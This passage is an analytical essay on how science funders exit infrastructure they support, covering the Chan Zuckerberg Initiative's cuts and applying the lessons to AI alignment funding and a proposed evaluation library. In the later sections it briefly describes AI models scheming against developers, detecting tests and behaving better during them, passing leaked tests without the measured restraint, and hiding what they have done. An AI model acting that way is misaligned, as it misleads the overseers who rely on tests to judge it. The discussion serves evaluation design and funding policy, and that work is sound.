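Meta's users had about five months to move. Scientists could still search for papers on Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, which were also free, as GeekWire had pointed out when CZI bought the company. It is unclear how many of Meta's users switched, or whether they could take their personal feeds with them.

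It is also unclear what happened to the code. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Science Workshop*, a public collection of its software, includes tools for analysing scientific papers, but none is labelled as Meta's. Another group wanting to continue the service would have had to rename it, and probably to make new agreements with publishers.

Microsoft closed a similar search engine, Microsoft Academic, at the end of 2021. Microsoft had released the search engine's dataset openly, and two other services, OpenAlex and The Lens, claim to be its successors. CZI's philanthropies also handled a later exit better. In November 2024 the Theiagen Global Health Initiative took over CZ GEN EPI, a tool for studying outbreaks using pathogen genomes, according to a note from CZ Biohub (2021). Theiagen renamed the tool and kept it running.

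### What to write into the first grant

A funder should plan its exit before making the first grant, because it has the most influence over the terms then and nobody yet depends on the resource. It need not know who will eventually pay. It does need to keep several exits possible, and a few conditions would help:

- The team publishes its code under an open licence and regularly deposits copies of the code and data elsewhere. TAIR puts its year-old data in Zenodo, a general repository. Sensitive records like UK Biobank's would need a secure archive instead.
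- The contract states who owns the name, the web address and the user accounts, and lets a successor use them.
- The funder gives at least a year's notice before it stops paying, and sets aside money for closing the resource properly.
- The team records what upkeep costs and who uses the resource. Phoenix could charge by use because TAIR had several years of visitor statistics.
- The funder and the team choose an exit by a fixed date, at least two years before the money ends.

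The taper can also depend on how much money the team raises elsewhere. If the funder cuts its grant by the full amount raised, the team gains nothing from raising money. If it cuts the grant by 50 cents for each dollar raised, a team that brings in $200,000 has $100,000 more to spend. The grant still needs a final date, or a team that raises nothing could keep the full amount forever.

Scientists who run databases rarely know how to price a subscription or negotiate with libraries, so the funder should pay for that work too. NSF gave CyVerse, which provides data-management tools to researchers, extra money so that Phoenix could advise it on supporting itself. TAIR's staff had to learn these skills while their grant was running out.

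### Does early self-sufficiency damage open access?

Critics of user fees argue that a funder who demands self-sufficiency is in effect asking a team to put up a paywall, which shuts out people who would cost almost nothing to serve. A laboratory that can't see TAIR's latest records might spend months on an experiment that someone else published in the past year. Celera's short-lived restrictions held back research, so even a one-year delay may do some harm.

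Subscriptions were still the right choice for TAIR because its staff had no prospect of another grant. If the curators had left, the database would have stayed free to everyone but become less accurate each year, which is a greater loss than a year's delay.

The objection is much stronger for a new resource. Reiser and colleagues warn that fees could slow a new database's growth and leave it with too little income to survive. They also doubt that a small community, or one with a good free alternative, could raise enough money. They suggest that some databases should move their data to an archive or merge with a larger resource.

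A funder that wants to protect open access should therefore ask institutions to pay for everyone before it asks users to pay. If that fails, the team can charge for part of the service. The Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, a Japanese database, began charging academics for bulk downloads when its funding fell, but let them keep browsing its web pages for free.

A funder also has to allow enough time for people to come to rely on the infrastructure. NSF supported TAIR for 14 years, and biologists around the world relied on it before they had to subscribe. A database in its third year could not expect 98% of its subscribers to renew.

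## What happens when a sole funder changes its strategy?

The staff of the plant database TAIR had four years' warning that their main grant would end, while the Primary School, a free school for low-income families in California, had 14 months' warning. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) had been the school's main funder since 2016 and ended its support as it concentrated its money on biology and AI. The school's closure is the best-documented case of how CZI's change of strategy affected a grantee, although a school is not scientific infrastructure.

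### From many causes to one

When Zuckerberg and Chan founded CZI in 2015, they pledged to give away Meta shares then worth $45bn. CZI worked on disease, education, housing, criminal justice and immigration. Observer's *Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan’s Philanthropy Shuffles Staff Amid A.I. Pivot* (2026) puts its grants since 2015 at more than $7bn. If the two figures count the same things, the couple's $4bn for basic science would be more than half of that, so science was probably CZI's largest cause long before CZI narrowed its focus almost entirely to it.

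CZI withdrew from the other causes over about five years. *The Chan-Zuckerbergs stopped funding social causes. 400 kids lost their school* (O'Donovan and Nix, 2025) traces the start of the withdrawal to shortly after the 2020 election. CZI moved its criminal justice work into a separate organisation and its immigration work to FWD.us, an advocacy group Zuckerberg co-founded. In 2023 it laid off 48 people from its education team.

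The remaining cuts came quickly. Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Refining Our Focus* (2025) reproduces a February 2025 email in which Marc Malandro, CZI's chief operating officer, told staff that it had ended its "social advocacy" funding and would no longer have a diversity team. In April the Primary School's board voted to close the school. By May CZI was telling housing and homelessness groups that it would not renew their grants, according to The Mercury News' *Mark Zuckerberg’s philanthropy quietly cuts funding for affordable housing, homelessness groups* (2025). CZI gave FWD.us nothing that year. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg's nonprofit cuts ties with the immigration advocacy group he co-founded* (2025) reports that CZI had provided over half of the roughly $400m given to the group since 2013.

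In November 2025 Zuckerberg and Chan announced that Biohub, whose budget is about $1bn a year, would receive "the vast majority of our resources". Biohub also took over EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models for biology, and made the company's co-founder, Alex Rives, its head of science. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) reports that EvolutionaryScale's 50 employees would join Biohub and that CZI did not disclose the purchase price. Biohub (2025) promised to increase its computing capacity tenfold, to 10,000 specialised processors, by 2028.

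CZI then cut about 70 jobs, or 8% of its staff, in early 2026. Redwood City Pulse's *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative to cut dozens of its tech employees* (2026) reports that the cuts affected software engineers, AI engineers and data scientists. At the time, Biohub was advertising for data scientists with a background in biology. Laid-off staff got 60 days' notice and 16 weeks' pay.

### Which science programmes survived

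| Programme for outside scientists | What happened |
|---|---|
| Essential Open Source Software for Science | Made its last awards in 2024; its team now runs a pooled fund |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Moved to a new nonprofit in March 2025, with $16m from CZI |
| Rare As One | Continues under Biohub, with a fourth round of grants |
| Science Diversity Leadership Awards | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Open Science Program Office | Retired in February 2026 |

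Rare As One supports groups of patients who organise research into their own rare diseases. Quartz (2026) reports that it has helped 94 groups since 2019 and directed more than $150m to the work. The programme fits Biohub's aim of curing disease, which probably helped it survive. The evidence on the diversity awards is weaker, and comes from Kowatek's *Mark Zuckerberg’s charity U-turns, ends DEI efforts*, a blog post summarising a Guardian report.

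The Open Science Program Office ran a website that explained how biomedical researchers can share their data, code and methods. According to Biohub's *Governance*, the office controlled the site as a "benevolent dictatorship". The site is still online, but nobody will update it, because the office has closed and no outside group shared control. This does little harm for now, since the site was mainly for Biohub's own researchers and general advice ages slowly.

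The job cuts could matter more, because CZI's engineers built most of CELLxGENE and the cuts affected people with similar skills. CZI has not said publicly which tools those people worked on, so it is unclear whether any widely used software lost its maintainers.

### Why CZI changed course

The founders say they learned where they could do the most good. Chan writes that CZI began by working in many areas and learned "where others might be better suited to lead". Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for concentrating on tools. Both founders also believe AI has brought their goal of curing or preventing all disease much closer.

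Critics see a political motive. Engadget accused Zuckerberg of "currying favor with whoever's in charge", and Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Cut Ties With Pro-Immigration Organization He Founded* (2025) links the break with FWD.us to the changes he made at Meta after Donald Trump's re-election. The federal government regulates Meta, so Zuckerberg had a business reason to avoid causes the new administration disliked.

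CZI had been leaving social causes since the Biden administration, which supports the founders' account. But Malandro's email says the leadership reviewed its programmes partly because of the "current legal and policy landscape", and the last cuts came within months of the inauguration. Politics probably had more effect on when and how completely CZI finished withdrawing than on its choice of science.

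Chan was also frustrated by the school's results, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *Chan Zuckerberg Abandon Model School They Funded* (Ravitch, 2026). In spring 2025, 26% of its older pupils exceeded the state's literacy standards, against 14% in the local district and 47% across California. CZI says it was concerned about the results, not the cost, and that the board decided to close the school. The board's chairman, Jean-Claude Brizard, said the board would not have closed it without its biggest funder's agreement. CZI's main reason is unclear, but the school could not continue without its money.

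### Measuring dependence on one funder

Funder concentration is the degree to which a project or field depends on one source of money. The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of the budget, but a project's exposure also depends on how much notice it gets and how much it has saved. If a project costs *C* a year, has *R* in reserve and loses a funder that pays a share *s* after *N* months of paid notice, it can keep operating in full for:

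months = *N* + 12 × *R* ÷ (*s* × *C*)

Suppose a database costs $2m a year and has $800,000 in reserve.

| Funder that leaves | Yearly gap | No notice | A year's paid notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 80% | $1.6m | 6 months | 18 months |
| Pays 25% | $0.5m | 19 months | 31 months |

Six months is rarely enough to replace a major funder. Sloan and the sky survey's astronomers spent about 18 months preparing and reviewing the proposal for phase five, even though they had worked together for decades. If the funder that provides 80% of the database's income left without notice, the database would need $2.4m in reserve to last 18 months. With a year's paid notice, the $800,000 it already has would cover the remaining six months. Saving the other $1.6m at $200,000 a year would take eight years.

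These figures are optimistic because the team may not be able to spend its entire reserve, and other funders may also leave. If the board sets aside $200,000 for redundancy pay and an archive, the team can operate for only four and a half months after losing the 80% funder. Some of the reserve may also be restricted to particular work.

The share itself can be misleading, because a project with grants from both CZI and Biohub depends on the same two people for both. A team should therefore group its grants by who can stop them. Likewise, a field may contain dozens of projects with several grants each and still depend on one family's fortune.

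### One funder or several?

A sole funder can act quickly. CZI bought a company and put the company's co-founder in charge of Biohub's science without persuading other donors. A sole funder can also coordinate the parts of a large project. Biohub plans to build instruments, use them to produce data and train models on its own computers. A delay in any one of these would hold up the rest, and if four foundations each paid for one part, any of them could cause such a delay.

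The case for relying on a rich funder's patience is weaker, because the funder can wait longer than a public agency but nobody can require it to. Zuckerberg wants to support tools that take 10 to 15 years to develop, which few public grants allow. But in 2018 Chan said that people had to be patient to see the school's full effect, and the school closed after ten years. A former administrator recalled advice from a similar school that results might take 20 years. HHMI also closed Janelia's 15-year programmes early.

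A project with several funders is more likely to lose some of its funding in a given year than a project with one, but less likely to lose all of it. If each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, a project with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. A project with four equal funders has a 34% chance of losing at least one and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all four. On average, both lose a tenth of their budget. The second project will have to look for money more often, but it will usually be able to keep most of its staff while it does.

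Other donors may be reluctant to support a project that starts with one rich funder. CZI had hoped that public money would eventually support the school's model, and Chan asked people she knew to contribute. Brizard found it hard to persuade donors, who wondered why they should support something "being funded by one of the wealthiest people in the world". Sloan's name also made it harder to attract other funders to the sky survey.

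A sole funder therefore makes most sense at the beginning, when speed matters and few people would suffer if the project failed. Once others depend on the resource, the funder should reduce its share of the funding while it is still committed. KSL reports that Biohub has started to bring in partners for its data project.

### Public money can stop too

Government grants offered little protection in 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled more than a thousand awards in April, according to NPR's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. It then cancelled 344 more because they "were not aligned with agency priorities". The same day, the White House proposed cutting $4.7bn from the NSF's $9bn budget.

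Sean Eddy, the biologist who lost his National Institutes of Health grant, recalls a letter saying that the work was of "absolutely no value to the US taxpayer". Congress restored much of the country's science funding in early 2026, but Texas Public Radio reported in May that advocates thought the money was reaching scientists too slowly. Eddy, who is 60, doubts his laboratory can recover.

A funder's healthy total budget doesn't help a team whose own award has stopped. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reports that NIH's overall budget suggests little has changed and hides deeper disruption. Grants from NIH and NSF also aren't two independent sources, because one administration oversaw the cancellations at both.

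CZI seems to have treated existing grants better than the agencies did. It mostly declined to renew them, and Malandro promised to honour a small number of earlier multi-year commitments, whereas the agencies cancelled awards that scientists were already spending. But Congress could restore some of the federal money, and no outside body could make CZI reverse its decision. A project with one public and one private funder is better protected than a project with two public or two private funders, because a single decision is less likely to end both sources of funding.

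### What to put in the contract

Kyra Brown, an activist in East Palo Alto, said of wealthy donors that "if nothing is legally binding, they're going to pull out". A multi-year commitment is binding only if the funder cannot cancel it at will. A five-year grant that the funder can end with 30 days' notice guarantees only 30 days of funding. Funders have good reason to keep the right to cancel for fraud or if a team stops doing the work, but the contract can list such grounds and leave out a change of strategy.

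A notice clause restricts a funder less than a long commitment, because the funder can still leave. It should cover non-renewal as well as cancellation, since most of CZI's grantees lost funding when a grant ended rather than when one was cancelled. CZI says it announced its change of focus nearly five years before it stopped funding FWD.us, according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg's CZI philanthropy stops funding the pro-immigration advocacy group he cofounded*. But a grantee cannot plan its budget around a general announcement without knowing which year its funding will stop.

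The school shows how a funder can ease a closure by giving notice and continuing to pay during that time. Every teacher returned for the final year, and staff arranged tours of other schools and helped parents apply. CZI also promised $50m over five years, which The Primary School says will support health care, early education and the pupils who move to the local district. The $50m is four times what CZI spent on the school in an average year. Parents were still shocked, and some had expected the school to last for decades.

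Reserves protect a project when a funder leaves, even if the funder breaks its contract. They are hard to build from ordinary grants, which usually have to be spent on specified work, but unrestricted gifts can go into them. Fortune (2025) contrasts CZI's concentration on science with the billions that MacKenzie Scott has given without restrictions. A funder that doesn't want to make unrestricted gifts could add 5% to each grant for the reserve, which would be $80,000 a year on an annual grant of $1.6m.

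Portable governance means that a project's leaders can keep its name, accounts and staff when the funder leaves. openRxiv now has this for bioRxiv and medRxiv, but the open-science website did not have it. Legal independence alone is not enough. The Primary School had its own board, but the board did not have the money to act on a disagreement with CZI.

An open licence is the cheapest safeguard and works even if all the others fail, because users can keep copying and changing the code or data after the organisation closes. But it doesn't fund staff to answer questions or correct errors, so a database that needs new records every week also needs notice before funding ends and a cash reserve to keep its curators.

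## Which of these lessons apply to funders of AI alignment research?

Most philanthropic money for alignment research comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If it changed course, it would affect a larger share of its field than CZI did, because alignment has no public funder on the scale of the National Institutes of Health.

### Who pays for alignment research

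Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and is on track for more than $1bn in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists best-guess funding figures for the main philanthropic funders. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because the bulletin counts more kinds of grants.

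| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies | $30m | $100m |
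| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Five smaller funds | Mostly quick grants to new projects | $19m | At least $30m |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 56% in 2026. The funding is as concentrated as if it were split equally among 1.8 funders in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026 (one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares).

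Coefficient's share of alignment funding is probably higher than 56%, because the OpenAI Foundation's $250m also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without that foundation, the share would be 65%. The list counts some money twice, and leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, another forum post, argues that several fields rely too heavily on Coefficient, and says that in AI safety it gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. In 2025, Coefficient gave at least ten times as much as each of the other funders in the table except Longview. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation will also be an exception.

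New donors would make the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz but more dependent on AI companies' share prices. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Tuna and Moskovitz invested early in its rival Anthropic and have moved that stake into a nonprofit. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued the stake at about $500m. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5tn. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at that price.

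Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. A fall in AI shares could leave several funders with less money at once, so a project backed by four of them would be less secure than one backed by four unrelated funders. Funders with ties to AI companies may also think alike. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Anthropic's Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

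Most of the new donors have not promised anything to alignment research. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares, about $75bn at the listing price, into a fund that could, for example, give to nonprofits and help workers affected by AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund will be a limited liability company and that Anthropic has not yet published how it will be governed. CZI has the same legal form, which left its founders a lot of discretion.

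Governments pay much less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs a pooled fund called the Alignment Project. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the first round awarded over £27m to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1m. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That announcement also promised a second round in summer 2026, but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

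It gives no reason, but it has lost some of the people who ran the first round. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and members of its alignment team have founded a research organisation called Resolution, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, and Coefficient gave them $160m. Even if a pooled fund keeps all its donors, it can lose staff to an organisation that another funder supports.

### Tools that alignment researchers already share

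AISI released Inspect, a free Python framework for testing language models, in 2024. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, decides how the model may work on them (for example, whether it can run code on a sealed-off computer) and specifies how to score the results. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, records every step and calculates the score. The same test can run on models from different companies with little rewriting. AISI maintains Inspect with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so British taxpayers pay for at least part of its upkeep.

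TransformerLens lets researchers record the numbers passing through each layer of a model, change some of them and see how the model's answer changes. If switching off one small part stops a model from correctly naming the country Paris is in, that part probably matters for recalling the fact. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, created the library, which now depends heavily on one maintainer, Bryce Meyer, and on outside contributors. Little public information is available about who pays for their time. Supporting a new family of models has often required new code.

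Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the results of such research. Researchers train a second, smaller network to break a model's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which match a recognisable idea, such as legal language. Neuronpedia shows which texts activate each feature and lets visitors strengthen a feature to see how the model's behaviour changes. The software engineer Johnny Lin started the site, and its supporters have included Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic.

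### What users agree on, and how long it lasts

Alignment is a small field compared with genetics, but governments and companies also use Inspect to test models for other reasons. Like alignment researchers, they need to run tasks, record the results and compare models, so there is a good case for sharing the software that does this.

Alignment researchers agree much less about what to test. Astronomers in the 1990s argued about galaxies, but they agreed on what a redshift was. Alignment researchers have no settled definition of a model that is scheming against its developers, and some doubt that tests could reveal scheming by a capable model. A funder that pays for a single official set of tests may entrench one side's view of the problem.

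Tests also become less useful much faster than star catalogues do. Once every new model passes a test, its results no longer distinguish between them. If the answers leak into training data, a model can pass without having the ability or the restraint the test was meant to measure. A model may also detect a test and behave better than usual during it.

Suppose a set of tests loses half its remaining value every year, while the software that runs it loses a tenth. Over five years, the tests would provide the equivalent of 1.9 years at full value and the software 4.1. A funder could treat the software as ordinary infrastructure but would have to keep buying new tests, much as Janelia's fly stock centre has to keep breeding flies.

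### Who could take over the cost

Sloan's sky survey sells universities early access to its data, but an evaluation library cannot sell AI companies early access to its tests, because the companies could train their models to pass them. Companies could instead pay for technical support or for running extra tests, as long as paying does not let them see the hidden questions before anyone else.

Universities would gain from a shared library but have little spare money for its upkeep. A government institute is a more natural host, since it needs the tests for its own work, and AISI already maintains Inspect. But the missing second round of the Alignment Project is a reason not to count on a programme before the government has paid for it.

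The OpenAI Foundation could also contribute. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says the foundation's work on model safety should include independent evaluators and "public infrastructure to verify models' safe deployment in practice". The foundation already accepts the argument for shared resources in biology. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125m in grants to create and preserve datasets, arguing that no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund some of them. One grant pays for competitions in which entrants cannot see the answers in advance. This design would also suit tests of AI models.

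The foundation would have a conflict of interest because it owns a large part of a company whose models the library would test. It could still be a useful minority funder if it had no say in which tests the library used or which results it published.

### Who controls the models

Astronomers can observe a star without anyone's permission, but alignment researchers depend on developers for access to models. Anyone can study a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and TransformerLens relies on published weights. Several of the most capable models are closed, so outsiders can usually send them questions but not look inside.

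In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see training data, source code and unfinished versions of models, depending on the assessment. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

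This is far more than most outside researchers get, but OpenAI sets many of the limits. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can look only at agreed models, periods and questions, and that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential supporting evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

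Wellcome and NIH could insist on rapid release of genome data because together they paid for 90% of the sequencing. Alignment philanthropists pay for almost none of the training of frontier models, so they have no such power over the companies. Before funding a library that needs inside access, a funder should get the company's written agreement to provide that access for the life of the grant. Without one, the library should be designed for open models and for closed models that anyone can query.

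### Leaks and faster capabilities

Some tests are dangerous in themselves. For example, a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen, with a marking guide, could teach a reader something about how to make one. Other tests are harmless but lose their value if they leak, and nobody can remove them from a model that has already been trained on them.

UK Biobank's experience suggests keeping such material on the library's own servers, where approved users can run tests without downloading them. Even then, a company that submitted 1,000 versions of a model could learn which changes raised its score without seeing a question, so the library would have to limit submissions.

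Evaluation tools can also speed up AI development, because reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored automatically, and a good test provides them. Interpretability can speed up development too. A method that shows why a model deceives its users may also show why it fails at mathematics. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, and ITPro reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

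Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) makes the same point about cybersecurity, where the skills that let a defender find and repair a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. The company offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open models, and asks researchers whether training can improve the defensive skills more than the offensive ones.

Large AI companies already build their own tests, so a public library would probably speed them up only a little, though it might help smaller developers more. A funder can reduce the risk by leaving out tasks that mainly measure how useful a model is and favouring ones that test whether it obeys limits, hides what it has done or behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. Developers could train against those tests too, which might make a model more honest or only better at recognising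 the tests. This is another reason to keep some of them hidden.

### Were the successes chosen with hindsight?

People study the sky survey and the human genome project because they succeeded. Anyone who draws lessons only from them will overestimate the chance that new infrastructure will work, and may copy habits that had nothing to do with the success. Sloan's patience, for example, looks wise because the telescope eventually worked.

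The troubled cases partly answer this objection, because they show how a well-funded resource can fail its users. CZI's search engine closed, eLife lost more than half of its submissions in a year, HHMI ended two 15-year programmes early and UK Biobank lost control of some of its data. Early trouble is a poor guide to the final outcome, however, since the sky survey ran late and over budget but still succeeded.

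But these cases can't show how often infrastructure fails, because they are famous too. The studies of databases are more useful here. They found that fewer than 15% of the community-run databases in palaeontology and related fields lasted ten years. If a $10m library has a 15% chance of lasting, it must be worth about $67m when it lasts to justify its cost, ignoring anything useful it does before it closes. At even odds, $20m would be enough. A test library can do its job in three years, so it can be valuable without lasting, but a funder that assumes success will be wrong more often than the famous cases suggest.

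Some funders accept a high failure rate. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that most of the fund's grants will produce little and that a few will make up for the rest. Accepting that many failures is reasonable for early research, where the funder bears most of the loss. When infrastructure fails, its users lose as well, so a funder can take more risk with a prototype but should be more careful once others depend on it.

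Alignment funders could also start collecting the missing evidence. They could list every infrastructure proposal they consider, including the ones they reject, and check three years later what each team built and who used it.

### The case for funding research directly

The best argument for paying researchers instead is that alignment may lack ideas more than tools. A better test would show sooner that a model is unsafe, but it would not make the model safe. An evaluation library also can't replace the work Resolution plans, which combines theory, experiments and automated research to become more confident that advanced systems are aligned. Resolution is seeking theorists who want to move fast and engineers who want more rigour (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

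Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. If so, a library that takes two years to build may be ready too late, whereas a researcher with a promising idea can start now. The Alignment Project could make about 17 grants of average size with $10m, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which gives the company's £5.6m contribution as $7.5m.

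People are scarcer than money in alignment research. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Four engineers together work about 7,200 hours a year, so a library they maintain for 500 researchers has to save each researcher more than 14 hours a year just to make up for the engineers' time. A widely used tool could easily save that much, but a library with 50 users would have to save each of them 144 hours a year.

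The same growth in funding also strengthens the case for infrastructure. A software library costing $2m a year would pay for itself if it made $1bn a year of research 0.2% more productive. If only a tenth of that research could use the library, it would need to make that research 2% more productive, which is still plausible for software that people use every week. Most of the money should go to research, but some should go to the tools that researchers share.

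### A $10m evaluation library, as an illustration

Suppose a nonprofit proposes to spend $10m over five years on a library of tests for deception and for disobeying limits. It would run the tests with Inspect rather than build and maintain rival software. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Year | Building | Upkeep | Reserve | Anchor funder pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
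| 1 | $1.5m | $0.3m | $0.2m | $1.8m | $0.2m |
| 2 | $1.0m | $0.8m | $0.2m | $1.6m | $0.4m |
| 3 | $0.3m | $1.5m | $0.2m | $1.2m | $0.8m |
| 4 | – | $1.8m | $0.2m | $0.8m | $1.2m |
| 5 | – | $1.8m | $0.2m | $0.6m | $1.4m |
| All | $2.8m | $6.2m | $1.0m | $6.0m | $4.0m |

Upkeep costs more than twice as much as building. In year four, $1m pays for four engineers at $250,000 each (including benefits), $500,000 buys new tests to replace worn-out ones, and $300,000 covers servers and the use of closed models. The salaries may be too low, since Coefficient is encouraging grantees to pay more to compete for staff.

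Few current grants last long enough for this plan. In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5m over one to three years. Coefficient's recent grants last two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The anchor funder would therefore have to make an unusually long commitment.

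Sharing the cost is more realistic. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one safety group. For the library, at least one other funder should be a government or a donor whose wealth does not come from AI shares. Companies could contribute up to a tenth of the budget, preferably in computing credits.

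If the anchor funder left without notice at the end of year one, the $200,000 reserve would cover the funder's $1.6m share of year two for only about six and a half weeks. By the end of year five, a $1m reserve would cover the funder's much smaller share for 20 months. The contract should therefore guarantee a year's paid notice from the start.

Coefficient recently approved $10m for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Sloan took far longer over phase five of the sky survey, which still overran. The library could move quickly without committing all the money at once:

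- **After one year,** two outside groups must have run the tests on models they did not build and obtained matching results. This is the library's equivalent of first light. If they fail, the funder pays for closure.
- **After two years,** at least 20 outside groups must be using the library regularly, and other funders must have signed for their $800,000 in year three. Otherwise the team stops building new features.
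- **After three years,** an independent reviewer checks whether the tests still distinguish between models and whether any developer has changed a model because of them. The funder and the team then choose an exit.

The team could also estimate how much time its help saves, which CZI did not do for its software programme. If 40 groups asked for hands-on help and the engineers could serve only 20, the team could choose by lottery which groups got it first, then compare the two sets a year later. With only 40 groups, the estimate would be rough.

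Anyone could download the code and practice tests under an open licence. The hidden tests would stay on the library's servers, where each developer could submit a model a few times a year and get back only its scores. The library would publish those scores. It would also release each hidden test once the test was a year old and no longer in use, unless its content was dangerous. Only government institutes and a few vetted laboratories could access the dangerous tests, and a second person would check every file that left the server.

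At the end of year five, a government institute could take over if it had budgeted the $1.8m a year for upkeep. If no one would pay that much, two engineers could keep the software working for about $500,000 a year, but the library would stop producing new tests. If no one would pay for that either, the reserve would cover an archive and several months' salary for the staff. The team would publish the remaining hidden tests, except for the dangerous ones, which it would hand to a government institute or destroy.
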